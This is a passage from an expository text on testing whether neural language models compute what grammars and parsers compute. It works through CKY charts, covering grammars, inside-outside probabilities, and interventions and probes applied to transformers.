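The output is "accept" if cell 1–6 contains S and "reject" otherwise. A cell depends only on shorter cells inside it, so no variable depends on itself. Cell 1–6 has ten parents, two for each of the five places to split the sentence. The grammar is a list of rules built into each mechanism, not a variable.

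The causal order runs from short stretches to long ones, but it is not an order in time. A parser that works from the right fills cell 4–6 before cell 1–2, while one that takes the oldest item first fills cell 1–2 before cell 4–6. Neither cell affects the other, so both parsers have the same causal model. An alignment with the chart can therefore support only the choice of items, and can't show which agenda a network uses, if it uses anything like one.

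A causal model needs the same variables for every input, but trees differ from sentence to sentence. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues solved this by using a dataset in which all sentences fit one template. A filler token replaces any missing adjective, adverb or negation, so every example has the same tree, and its nodes can be the variables. A chart needs no template, because it has a cell for each stretch of words, whether or not the words form a phrase. To cover sentences of any length, the model can have infinitely many cells and give unused ones a blank value. Geiger and colleagues do the same in *Causal Abstraction* for an algorithm that sorts lists of any length.

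### Changing the number of a phrase

The interchange interventions below use "the key near the door sticks" as the base input and "the keys near the doors stick" as the source. The chart parser accepts both. On the source, the cells for words 1–2, 4–5 and 1–5 all contain NP[pl].

| Cells copied from the source | Other cells that change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 ("the key near the door") | 1–6 | reject |
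| 4–5 ("the door") | 4–6 | accept |
| 1–2 ("the key") | 1–5, 1–6 | reject |
| 1–2, while 1–5 stays at NP[sg] | none | accept |

When cell 1–5 becomes plural, the rule S → NP[n] VP[n] can no longer join it to the singular verb, and no other split of the sentence works. When "the door" becomes plural, cell 3–5 still contains PP, because the rule PP → P NP[m] discards the number, so the rest of the subject and the verdict don't change. The last two rows show that the number of "the key" affects the verdict only through the larger phrase.

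A rival model with no phrases checks whether the verb agrees with the nearest noun before it. It also accepts both the base and the source, and its verdicts are correct whenever the two nouns have the same number. But if we copy the nearest noun's number from the source to the base, the rival model predicts "reject", while the chart parser still predicts "accept". An intervention can therefore distinguish the two models even on a set of sentences where they always give the same verdict.

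An intervention that makes the parser accept an ungrammatical sentence is stronger evidence than one that makes it reject a grammatical sentence, because almost any damage to a network could cause a rejection. For example, the parser rejects "the key near the door stick", but if we copy cell 1–5 from the plural source, the subject becomes plural and the parser accepts the sentence.

None of these tests rules out the ten-state device, which stores only the first noun's number and the device's current place in the pattern, because its verdict also depends on the number of the first noun and not the second. A different repair distinguishes it from the chart parser. In the scrambled base "the keys near door the stick", cell 3–5 is empty. If we copy this cell from "the key near the door sticks", it contains PP, which attaches to the plural "the keys", and the parser accepts. The ten-state device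 can't be repaired this way because it enters its rejecting state at "door" and loses the number of "keys". Copying a later state from the other sentence would also copy "singular", so the device would reject "stick".

A network that passed this test would represent the prepositional phrase separately from the subject's number. Researchers would also have to check that the copied activity doesn't just contain the words "the" and "door" in the right order, since copying these would amount to correcting the input.

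### Where the chart and the tree differ

The sentence's tree has eleven category nodes, but the chart has twelve items. The extra one is [S, 4–6], which labels "the door sticks" as a sentence. These three words are a sentence by themselves, but they are not a phrase in the longer sentence. CKY adds this item because it tries every stretch of words regardless of what surrounds it.

No other item depends on this one, since no rule of the toy grammar has S on the right. But the alignment still needs a counterpart in the network for every cell, so a network that built exactly the phrases in the tree would fail because it would have nothing to match cell 4–6. In this case, we can delete the cell from the model before testing.

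This is harder with ambiguous sentences. In "the key near the door near the doors sticks", the phrase "the key near the door" belongs only to the tree in which the key is near the doors, and "the door near the doors" belongs only to the tree in which the door is. The chart contains both phrases. If we empty the cell for "the door near the doors", the parser still accepts the sentence, because the first tree is intact. So an unchanged verdict doesn't show that a network has no record of a phrase.

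In another respect, the chart contains less than the tree. The cell for the whole subject of this sentence contains NP[sg] but doesn't record which way the parser built it. Shieber and colleagues describe how to store a tree with each item, but then two derivations of the same phrase count as different items, and the parser loses the main benefit of a chart, which is having to prove each fact only once.

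### Other parsers for the same grammar

Shieber and colleagues put several other parsers into the same format. A *shift-reduce* parser reads from left to right and keeps a stack of the categories it has built so far. It either moves the next word onto the stack or replaces categories at the top of the stack by the category that can consist of them. A *top-down* parser keeps a list of the categories it has yet to find, starting with S. It either replaces the first category on the list by what it can consist of, or checks off the next word. For the example sentence, the paths that lead to the right tree look like this:

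| Words read so far | Shift-reduce: found | Top-down: still to find |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | (nothing) | S |
| the key | NP[sg] | PP, VP[sg] |
| the key near | NP[sg], P | NP[sg], VP[sg] |
| the key near the | NP[sg], P, D | N[sg], VP[sg] |
| the key near the door | NP[sg] | VP[sg] |
| the key near the door sticks | S | (nothing) |

Both parsers apply the same eleven rules and build the same tree, but one applies S → NP[n] VP[n] last and the other applies it first. A causal model of either parser would have a variable for the contents of its stack or list at each step, instead of a cell for each stretch of words.

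After five words, the two models make the same prediction as the chart. If we change NP[sg] to plural on the stack, or VP[sg] to plural on the list, the parser will reject "sticks". But one word earlier, the models differ. The top-down parser still has to find N[sg] and VP[sg] at that point. If we change N[sg] to N[pl], this path fails at "door", although making "the door" plural in the chart was harmless. In the chart, the phrase's number comes from the noun, whereas the top-down parser guesses a number and the noun has to match it. A complete top-down parser would pursue the plural guess in parallel, but that path also fails at "door", so the parser would reject the sentence.

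Jay Earley's algorithm combines the two approaches. Its items record how far the parser has got with a rule, for example that it has found the singular noun phrase in S → NP[sg] VP[sg] and still needs the verb phrase. No node in the tree corresponds to such a half-finished rule. Earley's parser looks only for categories that could be useful at the current point. After "near" it looks for a noun phrase but not a sentence, so it does not record "the door sticks" as a sentence. If a network did represent "the door sticks" as a sentence, that would be evidence for CKY over Earley's algorithm, but not for or against the grammar.

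### Type transparency and covering grammars

How closely does a parser have to follow a grammar to count as using it? Berwick and Weinberg distinguish several versions of *type transparency*, the hypothesis that the parser's operations mirror the grammar's rules. The strongest requires an isomorphism, a one-to-one match. If the grammar derives a sentence with four operations, the parser has to take four as well. (The derivational theory of complexity, which predicted how hard sentences are from the length of their derivations, relied on this version.)

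A weaker version requires only a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the grammar's distinctions but lets the parser add more. Five steps in the grammar might become seven or eight in the parser, as long as more complex derivations still require more complex parsing. The shift-reduce parser meets this condition. Under the toy grammar, a sentence of n words takes 2n − 1 rule applications, and the parser adds n steps for reading the words. The six-word example sentence takes 11 steps in the grammar and 17 in the parser.

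The linguist Joan Bresnan proposed a still weaker requirement, that different types of grammatical rule must correspond to different types of processing, but the parser needn't mirror individual rules. Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett concluded that the parser preserves only the grammar's levels of representation, such as the structures before and after movement, and uses its own operations to get from one to the other. Berwick and Weinberg (1985) note in *The psychological relevance of transformational grammar* that, in the weakest case, parser and grammar might agree only on inputs and outputs.

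Berwick and Weinberg recommend an idea between these extremes, taken from research on programming languages. One grammar *covers* another if both generate the same strings and a simple mapping turns the first grammar's parses into the second grammar's structures. "Simple" usually means that the mapping replaces each rule used in the parse with a fixed, possibly empty, sequence of rules from the second grammar. The mapping can run from left to right during the parse, with a fixed amount of work per rule. Without such a limit, any grammar could cover any other that generates the same strings.

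For example, the toy grammar's rule NP[n] → NP[n] PP is *left-recursive*, meaning that its right-hand side begins with the category it expands. Such a rule can trap a naive top-down parser in a loop. We number the phrase rules in their original order, so that rule 1 forms a sentence, 2 joins "the" to a noun, 3 attaches a prepositional phrase and 4 builds one. The following grammar generates the same strings without left recursion. The word rules stay the same, and the right-hand column gives the toy rules that replace each new rule.

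```
     Covering grammar          Replace by
a    S     →  D N[n] A[n]      2
b    A[n]  →  VP[n]            1
c    A[n]  →  P X A[n]         (nothing)
d    X     →  D N[m] B         2
e    B     →  P X B            (nothing)
f    B     →  (no words)       4 3
```

On "the key near the door sticks", a top-down parser applies a, c, d, f and b in that order. Replacing each with its entry in the right-hand column gives 2, 2, 4, 3, 1, which builds "the key", builds "the door", joins "near" to "the door", attaches the result to "the key", and adds the verb. The result is the original tree. The translation also preserves ambiguity: the sentence with two prepositional phrases has two parses under the covering grammar, a c d e d f f b and a c d f c d f b, which translate into its two trees under the toy grammar.

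The intermediate structures are very different. In the covering grammar's parse of the example sentence, "near the door" is not a phrase, so a network that ran this parser would have nothing to match the chart's cell 3–5. Instead, "near the door sticks" forms a phrase of category A, although it is not a phrase in the toy grammar. The toy grammar therefore rules out parsers that return "near the door sticks" as a phrase, but not parsers that use it as an intermediate unit in building the correct tree.

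According to Nijholt's *On the Covering of Left Recursive Grammars*, every context-free grammar that meets some mild conditions has a cover without left recursion. Nijholt notes that the usual method of removing left recursion does not in general preserve the original parses, but the method that produces this cover does.

### Dividing the credit

Because an alignment with the CKY chart tests the grammar and the parser together, a supporter of the grammar could blame a failure on the parser and try again with Earley's algorithm or with a cover. Berwick and Weinberg think researchers should do this. They would first hold the grammar fixed and vary the machine that runs the parser, then vary the covering map too, and try a different grammar only if both steps fail. The alternative is a single theory of grammar, parser and machine, which researchers would have to reformulate after every mismatch.

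The strategy is reasonable when little is known about the parser, but it makes a grammar hard to refute. In their own work on human sentence processing, Berwick and Weinberg showed that two rival theories of grammar could both fit the experimental results, given suitable parsers, and concluded that the results favored neither. Neural networks have the advantage that researchers can test many parsers on the same system and intervene on it as often as they like.

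We can also hold the parser fixed and vary the grammar, since different grammars may fit the same sentences. Suppose we replace NP[n] → NP[n] PP by N[n] → N[n] PP, so that "near the door" attaches to "key" before "the" does. The new grammar generates the same strings, but its tree contains the phrase "key near the door" instead of "the key". A CKY parser with this grammar still puts NP[sg] in cell 1–2, because "the key" can be a noun phrase elsewhere, but the parse of this sentence doesn't depend on that cell. If we make the cell plural, the parser accepts the sentence, whereas with the original grammar it rejects it. The parser is the same in both cases, so if a network behaves in one way and not the other, the better match is due to the grammar. The result would be more convincing if the same grammar also matched the network better with other parsers.

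A more ambitious idea is to attribute to the grammar whatever is true of every parser that covers it. This would remove accidents such as the sentence "the door sticks" in the CKY chart, but keep more than the verdicts. For instance, the ten-state device does not cover the toy grammar, because it goes through only one sequence of states on a sentence with two trees, and no rule-by-rule mapping can produce two trees from one sequence.

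The class of parsers to compare is very large, however. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Vieira, 2023) presents a system that takes algorithms such as CKY, written as short declarative programs, and searches for faster versions by applying changes that preserve their meaning. Textbook CKY's running time grows with k³n³, where n is the number of words and k the number of categories. A known improvement reduces this to k²n³ + k³n² by first combining each right-hand phrase with the rules that could use it. For "sticks", the improved parser would store that a singular noun phrase to the left would complete a sentence. The ordinary chart has no variable for this, although both parsers produce the same trees.

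If we abstract from these parsers until they all agree, we may be left with a function from strings to sets of trees, and no intermediate variables to test. Geiger and colleagues go through a similar exercise with bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. They start from a causal model with variables for every comparison on every pass. They then delete the comparisons, merge the successive values at each list position into one variable, and keep only its final value. This removes the order of the steps, along with everything else that distinguishes bubble sort from other sorting methods, so the final model only maps unsorted lists to sorted ones.

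Restricting the class to covering grammars does not solve this, because it can't separate even the two toy grammars. The one that attaches "near the door" to "the key" and the one that attaches it to "key" cover each other. Translating between their parses only requires moving the step that joins "the" to its noun, either to just after the noun or to after all its prepositional phrases. Fixed replacements for individual rules can do this in both directions, provided that the rules for single words count as steps too. Two such mappings can be applied in a row, so any grammar that covers one of the two also covers the other, and whatever all the covering parsers share belongs equally to both. The CKY test separated them only because it assumed a parser that follows the grammar's own rules. A looser link between grammar and parser makes the result depend less on the choice of parser, but it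 makes the grammars harder to distinguish.

In a reply to Berwick and Weinberg's first article, the linguist Edward Stabler raised a related worry about loose links. He asked why a parser that may leave out one of the grammar's levels shouldn't leave out others. Berwick and Weinberg answer that the omission must have a reason. In "the problem was solved", for example, the structure after movement contains a silent marker behind "solved", which shows that "the problem" is the object of "solved". A parser that builds this structure has little need to build the structure before movement separately.

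They also deny that parsing is the only evidence for a grammar. On their view, linguists should prefer grammars that explain how children can learn a language from simple data, and the best working hypothesis is that learning, speaking and understanding all use the same representation. If so, facts about acquisition could favour one of two grammars that cover each other, even though the trees of each can be recovered from the other.

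## Whether trained networks compute what a parser computes

A cell in a CKY chart either contains a given category or doesn't, whereas a language model outputs probabilities, so a parser that computes probabilities is a more natural candidate to align with a trained network.

### Inside and outside probabilities

A *probabilistic context-free grammar* gives every rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one category add up to 1. The toy grammar might have these:

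```
S      →  NP[sg] VP[sg]   0.5        S      →  NP[pl] VP[pl]   0.5
NP[n]  →  D N[n]          0.8        NP[n]  →  NP[n] PP        0.2
PP     →  P NP[sg]        0.5        PP     →  P NP[pl]        0.5
N[sg]  →  key             0.5        N[sg]  →  door            0.5
N[pl]  →  keys            0.5        N[pl]  →  doors           0.5
```

The other word rules have probability 1. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of all the rules in it.

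The *inside probability* of a category over a stretch of words is the probability that the category expands into exactly those words. A parser can compute it for short stretches first and then for longer ones. For every matching rule and every place to split the stretch, it multiplies the rule's probability by the inside probabilities of the two parts, and then it adds up the products. The thesis *Parsing Inside-Out* credits this algorithm to Baker (1979) and calls it "extremely similar" to CKY. For "the key near the door sticks", the main steps are:

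```
inside(NP[sg], "the key")                =  0.8 × 0.5        =  0.4
inside(NP[sg], "the door")               =  0.8 × 0.5        =  0.4
inside(PP, "near the door")              =  0.5 × 0.4        =  0.2
inside(NP[sg], "the key near the door")  =  0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2  =  0.016
inside(S, the whole sentence)            =  0.5 × 0.016      =  0.008
```

The *outside probability* is the probability that S expands into the words before the stretch, then the category, then the words after it. The parser works downwards from S, which has an outside probability of 1 over the whole sentence. It calculates the outside probability of each part of a phrase by multiplying the phrase's outside probability by the rule's probability and by the inside probability of the other part. If a part could belong to several larger phrases, the parser adds the results.

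```
outside(NP[sg], "the key near the door")  =  1 × 0.5 × 1      =  0.5
outside(NP[sg], "the key")                =  0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2  =  0.02
outside(S, "the door sticks")             =  0
```

The product of a phrase's inside and outside probabilities is the probability of the sentence with that phrase in its tree. For "the key" this is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, which is the probability of the whole sentence, so the phrase is certain to be in the tree. "The door sticks" has an inside probability of 0.2 as a sentence, but its outside probability is 0 because no rule has S on its right-hand side. The outside pass therefore removes this item, which CKY leaves in its chart. In the sentence with two prepositional phrases, the product for "the key near the door" is exactly half the sentence's probability, because the two trees are equally likely and only one of them contains the phrase.

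### Why a next-word predictor would gain from them

After "the key near the door", the next word must be "near" or "sticks". The noun phrase "the door" ends here with probability 0.8, and if it does, the subject also ends with probability 0.8, so the best prediction is 0.64 for "sticks", 0.36 for "near" and 0 for "stick". If "near the doors" follows, the best prediction is a weighted average over two possible trees. Two noun phrases could still take another "near" phrase in one tree and three in the other, and the probability of "sticks" falls to about 0.57.

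A model can compute such predictions from inside and outside probabilities. If only the last word is missing, its outside probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, are the best possible prediction. In next-word prediction, the end of the sentence is unknown, so the model also has to sum over possible continuations.

However, good predictions do not prove that a network computes these quantities. In the toy language, the correct probability of "sticks" depends only on how many prepositional phrases precede it. A device that counts them and looks up the answer would predict just as well without representing any phrases.

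### What probes found in trained networks

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer has a list of numbers, called a state, for each word, and updates the states in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from one word's state to another's. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. They proved that the inside-outside algorithm predicts the hidden word optimally if the text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar.

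They also showed how to build a transformer that runs the algorithm. For sentences of up to L words, it needs 2L − 1 layers. The first layers compute inside probabilities for longer and longer stretches of the sentence, and the rest compute outside probabilities for shorter and shorter ones. With a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed English text, each layer needs about 1,600 attention heads. The transformer BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. An approximate version of the algorithm needs only 15 heads per layer and still parses fairly well, but it needs just as many layers.

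Zhao and colleagues trained models on random sentences from this grammar, which have English-like structure but no coherent meaning. They then fitted probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from the network's states. A linear probe on a 12-layer network recovered trees with an average F1 score of 71, against 82 for the inside-outside algorithm itself. (F1 combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the probe finds.) Other probes estimated the probability that a stretch of words formed a phrase. The linear probe's estimates correlated at 0.88 with the true values for two-word stretches but only 0.51 for ten-word stretches. A small neural network used as a probe did better, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.77.

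Zhao and colleagues studied trained networks only by probing them, and did not test the effects of changing their states. One of their results also suggests that the networks do not follow the construction. A three-layer network scored 70 on the tree probe, almost as high as the twelve-layer network, although the construction with three layers could handle only two-word sentences. The states may well contain approximate phrase probabilities, but the network must have computed them another way.

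In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied left-to-right models with the architecture of GPT-2, using artificial grammars they designed with seven levels and strings of up to 729 symbols. The hard grammars have only three symbols per level, so a few neighbouring symbols rarely reveal which phrase they belong to. For the hardest grammar, linear probes on a GPT-2 variant that encodes relative positions identified the phrases containing a symbol with 93 to 100 percent accuracy, depending on the level, compared with 45 to 71 percent for an untrained network. A phrase's category was readable near its last symbol.

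The attention heads showed a matching pattern, in which the end of one phrase attended strongly to the end of the phrase just before it, even after a correction for distance. A chart parser that stored every phrase at its last word would need this connection, because to join words 1–2 to words 3–5 it would have to read from word 2 at word 5. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the networks use something like a chart algorithm.

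Their evidence for this comes from probes and attention statistics, and they did not intervene on the phrase representations. Attention patterns can mislead, as *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) found for heads that connect verbs with their subjects. Disrupting these heads changed the models' syntactic predictions significantly more than disrupting randomly chosen heads did, but only on one of two measures. The probes also tested only for phrases in the correct tree, so they can't distinguish CKY from Earley's algorithm, because both record those phrases.

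### How the computation emerges during training

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, followed the process through training. The grammars have three levels of rules, with eight symbols at each level. Each symbol has 2 randomly chosen rules that expand it into a pair of symbols from the next level and 16 that expand it into a triple. Sentences have 8 to 27 words and 1,872 possible tree shapes. A quarter of all pairs and of all triples are legitimate phrases, so many stretches look like phrases by accident.

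The networks were GPT-2-style transformers with 3, 6 or 12 layers. They learned to predict only the last word of each sentence, not every next word as ordinary language models do. Parley tested them on 27-word sentences in which every expansion is a triple. Only about one in 8,000 training sentences has this shape, so the networks could hardly have memorised it.

Prediction error fell in steps, and Parley probed the networks once at each plateau:

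| Stage | Training step | Basis for predicting word 27 | Newly readable phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | The two words before it, with unclear phrase boundaries | none |
| 1b | 16,384 | The same two words, with the right boundary | words 22–24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | The two lowest levels of rules | words 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | All three levels | words 1–9 |

At stage 1a, the network can't determine whether the last three words form a triple or only the last two belong together. Parley's approximate formula gives a predicted error of ln 2 + ¾ ln 2, or about 1.21, equivalent to choosing between 3.4 equally likely words. Once the network identifies words 22–24 as a phrase, it can infer that the last three words also belong together, and the predicted error falls to ln 2, or 0.69, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely words. The errors at the later plateaus match those of an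 inside-outside algorithm that uses only the lowest two levels of rules, and then of one that uses all three.

The two halves of the network also seem to do different computations. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, the phrase over words 1–9 was already fully readable at the middle layer. Parley then trained a new output stage on the last position after each layer, which amounts to removing the layers above it. The predictions kept improving through the second half of the network until they reached the optimum. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second half as the outside pass. In contrast, when all training sentences had the same tree shape, each layer of a three-layer network brought the predictions to the optimum for one more level of rules. Three layers were not enough when the shapes varied, even with about ten million training steps.

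This is more detailed evidence than a single probe of a finished network, because each drop in error coincides with a phrase the algorithm would need at that point. But Parley did not intervene on the networks either. The probes of the second half were used only to predict the final word, not the outside probabilities of larger phrases, and the final word should become easier to predict towards the output in almost any successful network.

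An interchange intervention would be a better test. One could copy the middle-layer state at word 9 from another sentence into the base sentence and run the remaining layers. The algorithm predicts exactly how the probabilities for the last word should change. To test intermediate values, one would also have to set a variable to, say, 0.3. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, developed a method for this and applied it to verb bias, the degree to which a verb favours one sentence structure over another. Editing verb bias in large language models changed which structures they preferred.

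It also matters that the rest of the network runs on the changed states. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removed stack representations only from a network's final states, which tests whether the output stage uses these representations but not whether earlier layers compute with them.

### What a transformer can compute

Constructions like that of Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, asked how large a transformer has to be to decide whether a string belongs to a context-free language. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fixed number of layers suffices for all such languages. They therefore considered *looped* transformers, which repeat some of their layers more often for longer inputs, and *padded* ones, which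 receive extra blank symbols as working space. For an input of N words, the following resources are enough, up to a constant factor:

| Type of language | Blank symbols | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Any context-free language | N⁶ | log N |
| Unambiguous (at most one tree per string) | N³ | (log N)² |
| Unambiguous and linear (at most one category on the right of each rule) | N² | log N |

CKY would need more rounds than this, because it builds some phrases one step at a time. The general construction uses phrases with a gap, such as "the key near …" with a noun phrase missing. The network can work on the gapped phrase and the missing phrase in parallel and then join them. It can always cut a tree into fairly balanced pieces, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of N. However, this requires a lot of working space. For 25 words, N⁶ is about 244 million and N³ is 15,625.

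A network that worked like this would produce correct outputs, but it would be hard to align with an ordinary chart because it would need variables for gapped phrases, which are not nodes in the tree.

The theorems concern idealised transformers with hand-chosen weights. Jerad and colleagues also trained transformers, and found that looping and padding often improved accuracy, by 4 to 8 percentage points on harder languages such as palindromes. But better accuracy doesn't show that the networks learned the algorithm used in the proof.

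*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives another existence proof, for grammars with a fixed number of levels and no recursion. In its construction, the number of layers grows only in proportion to the number of levels, but the number of neurons grows with the number of possible tree shapes. Parley's grammar already has 1,872 shapes with three levels, and the number rises extremely fast with more levels. Trained networks therefore probably use a method that needs fewer neurons.

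### The limits of reading from left to right

In a GPT-style transformer, a word's state can depend only on that word and the words before it. In "the key near the door sticks", the words up to "key" don't determine whether the subject ends there. The network can represent "the key" as a noun phrase at that point, but it can't represent the five-word subject as complete before "door".

Four of the twelve CKY items end at "door": the noun, "the door", "near the door" and the whole subject. Each of the last three depends on the one before it. If each layer can perform only one join at each word, the network needs three successive layers at "door" to complete the subject, whereas it could complete "the key" three words earlier. Parsing can therefore proceed both from earlier to later words and from lower to higher layers. An experimenter who wants to change the grammatical number of the whole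 subject should look for it at "door" or later, in a layer above those that build the subject's parts.

Long sentences can require more layers than a network has. If every prepositional phrase attaches to the noun just before it, then k prepositional phrases require 2k + 1 successive joins at the last noun. A network with few layers could avoid this by recording, once it has read "key", that a singular verb phrase is still to come, and carrying that prediction forward much as a top-down parser does. If it did, a failed alignment with a bottom-up chart would provide little evidence about the grammar.

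The outside pass is restricted in a similar way. The outside probability of "the key" depends on later words, so the network can't store it at "key" and has to compute it at a later word. This problem doesn't arise in Parley's task, because predicting the last word requires outside probabilities only for stretches that end at the last word.

The network also can't revise the states of earlier words when a later word shows that the analysis they encode is wrong, although later states can encode a correction. Garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a structure that a later word rules out, are a good way to study this in models trained on ordinary text.

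### Changing a network's analysis of a sentence

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) tests language models, mainly the small Pythia-70m, on fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". The next token can be a comma if "the bill" is the object of "signed", or "was" if "the bill" is the subject of the main clause. Hanna and Mueller divided the model's activity into thousands of *features*, few of which are active at a time. For this type of sentence, 65 features had a sizeable effect on the choice between the comma and "was". Most of these features detected single words, but some responded to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses.

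The model normally preferred the comma. Hanna and Mueller then turned the subject features on and the object features off at the last noun, and moved the end-of-clause signal from the noun to the verb. This reversed the preference, but changing the same number of random features had no effect. The model therefore uses something like a variable for the noun's grammatical role. In the unaltered model, features for both readings were active at once, as expected if the model keeps several parses open.

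However, the 65 features are far from a complete account. They scored 3.48 on a faithfulness measure, and the features for a second sentence type scored 0.20, where a score of 1 means that the selected features alone reproduce the full model's preference. In a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, answers to questions about the completed sentences depended on almost entirely different features. So even a syntactic feature that has a causal effect may serve only one of the tasks for which a competence grammar would supply the structure.

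Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether a sentence that invites a misreading affects how models read the text after it. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" looks like the object of "hunted" until "ran" shows that it is a subject. Ding measured whether reading this sentence made models more likely to treat "the baby" as an object in a following fragment, "While the nurse washed the baby". To remove the effects of punctuation and verb choice, Ding took the difference between this sentence and a version with a comma after "hunted", then subtracted the same difference for sentences with "slept", which can't take an object.

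The abandoned analysis raised the odds of the object reading in the fragment in all 22 models in this experiment, although the effect in the small Pythia-160M was not distinguishable from zero. On average, it roughly doubled those odds, which was 76 percent of the effect of a sentence in which the man actually hunts the deer.

Ding then looked for the source of the effect in nine models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. Ding used an interchange intervention, replacing the states of "the deer" at every layer with those from the comma version, where it is a subject from the start, and recomputing the rest of the sentence. On average 37 percent of the effect remained, and in the two largest models it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. As a further control, Ding used states of "the deer" from another context in which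 it still looked like an object. Between 70 and 111 percent of the effect remained, so the replacement itself did not cause the reduction.

When the network processes later text, it therefore still draws on the old analysis, which is encoded in states that it computed before "ran" and could not revise. The old analysis resembles a chart item that stays in the chart after its outside probability has dropped to almost nothing. An ideal inside-outside parser would give such an item almost no weight in its final analysis, but in the models the old analysis still influences the choice of structure in the next sentence.

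One of Ding's controls bears on which parser the models resemble. In "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", the words "hunted the deer" are adjacent, but the passive rules out "the deer" as the object of "hunted". A bottom-up parser like CKY might still record "hunted the deer" as a phrase, whereas Earley's algorithm would not look for it. The median trace of the object reading was only 12 percent of the garden-path effect, which fits Earley better, but it was 45 percent in Llama 3.1 70B and more than half in two other models. Larger models may use the surrounding clause less strictly, or adjacent words may matter for reasons unrelated to either parser.

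The experiment shows where the information is but doesn't provide a precise alignment map. Ding also fitted a direction in the network's activity that separates subjects from objects, and moved the states of "the deer" along it. This removed more of the trace than random directions did, but only in three of seven models. The grammatical role seems to involve more than one direction.

Comparisons with human reading times don't show whether a network computes what a parser computes either. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tested language models with a built-in parser and limited how many parses they could keep. The limit increased the predicted difficulty of garden-path sentences, but the predicted effect was still orders of magnitude smaller than the human one. Low surprisal therefore doesn't show that a model has kept the correct parse among its candidates.

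### From artificial grammars to English

The result from artificial grammars most likely to carry over to natural language is that networks can learn about phrases from strings alone, without trees. This makes it less surprising that English models contain similar information. The order of learning may also partly carry over. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, found that a masked-word model learned how the parts of an artificial construction fit together after about 4,000 steps, but learned which words tend to accompany the whole construction only after 39,200.

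The particular algorithm is less likely to transfer. Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately made their grammars hard enough that a network would need something like a chart. They found that a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank is much easier, because a few neighbouring categories often reveal the phrase, and that GPT-2-style models with about 100,000 parameters can learn it. Real English also offers clues from meaning, such as the fact that politicians sign bills. Hanna and Mueller's word detectors suggest that models do use such shortcuts alongside syntactic features. The grammars of Parley and of Allen-Zhu and Li also have separate symbols for each level, so no phrase can contain another of the same category. English noun phrases often contain other noun phrases, and the toy grammar allows this with the rule NP[n] → NP[n] PP.

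Researchers also don't know the true trees for English sentences. In an artificial language, the experimenter knows the true tree and can compute the optimal prediction, so a mismatch must come from the network or from the assumed algorithm. In English, it could also come from the assumed grammar. For example, in "the key near the door", a network might treat "key near the door" as a phrase because it learned the analysis that combines "key" with "near the door" before adding the first "the". This would count as an error for a probe trained on the analysis that combines "the" and "key" first.

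Studies with a known grammar have relied mostly on probes, while the clearest interventions concern a few ambiguities in English. Running interchange interventions on networks like Parley's first would show whether the method can identify a parser when the grammar is known. If it cannot, failure to find an alignment in English would be weak evidence against any grammar.

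## Treating derivation steps as variables

Researchers have to add a parser to a grammar before they can align the two with a network. A derivation seems to need less of an addition, because the grammar's own rules lead from each line to the next. The proposal is to make every line of the derivation a variable and every rule application the mechanism that produces the next line. For the toy sentence, "the key near the door sticks", the causal model looks like this:

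```
L0   :=  S
L1   :=  L0 after the rewriting that C1 specifies
L2   :=  L1 after the rewriting that C2 specifies
...
L11  :=  L10 after the rewriting that C11 specifies
```

Each choice C specifies which category to rewrite and which rule to use. The choices are the model's inputs, and L11 is the finished sentence. This model fits a network that produces sentences better than one that reads them, because a network that reads receives only the words and would have to work out the choices from them, as a parser does.

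### One tree, many sequences

The model assumes a particular order of rule applications, and the toy grammar doesn't supply one. Two common conventions are to always rewrite the leftmost category and to always rewrite the rightmost one. (All the numbers here are singular, so the labels leave them out.)

```
Step   Leftmost                          Rightmost
 0     S                                 S
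 1     NP VP                             NP VP
 2     NP PP VP                          NP sticks
 3     D N PP VP                         NP PP sticks
 4     the N PP VP                       NP P NP sticks
 5     the key PP VP                     NP P D N sticks
 6     the key P NP VP                   NP P D door sticks
 7     the key near NP VP                NP P the door sticks
 8     the key near D N VP               NP near the door sticks
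 9     the key near the N VP             D N near the door sticks
10     the key near the door VP          D key near the door sticks
11     the key near the door sticks      the key near the door sticks
```

Both derivations have eleven steps and give the same tree, but the only lines they share are S, the line after it and the finished sentence. The second step rewrites NP in one derivation and VP in the other. Across the 8,960 possible orders, the line after step 7 can be any of 23 different lines. Someone must therefore choose an order before "the line after step 7" refers to something we can look for in a network.

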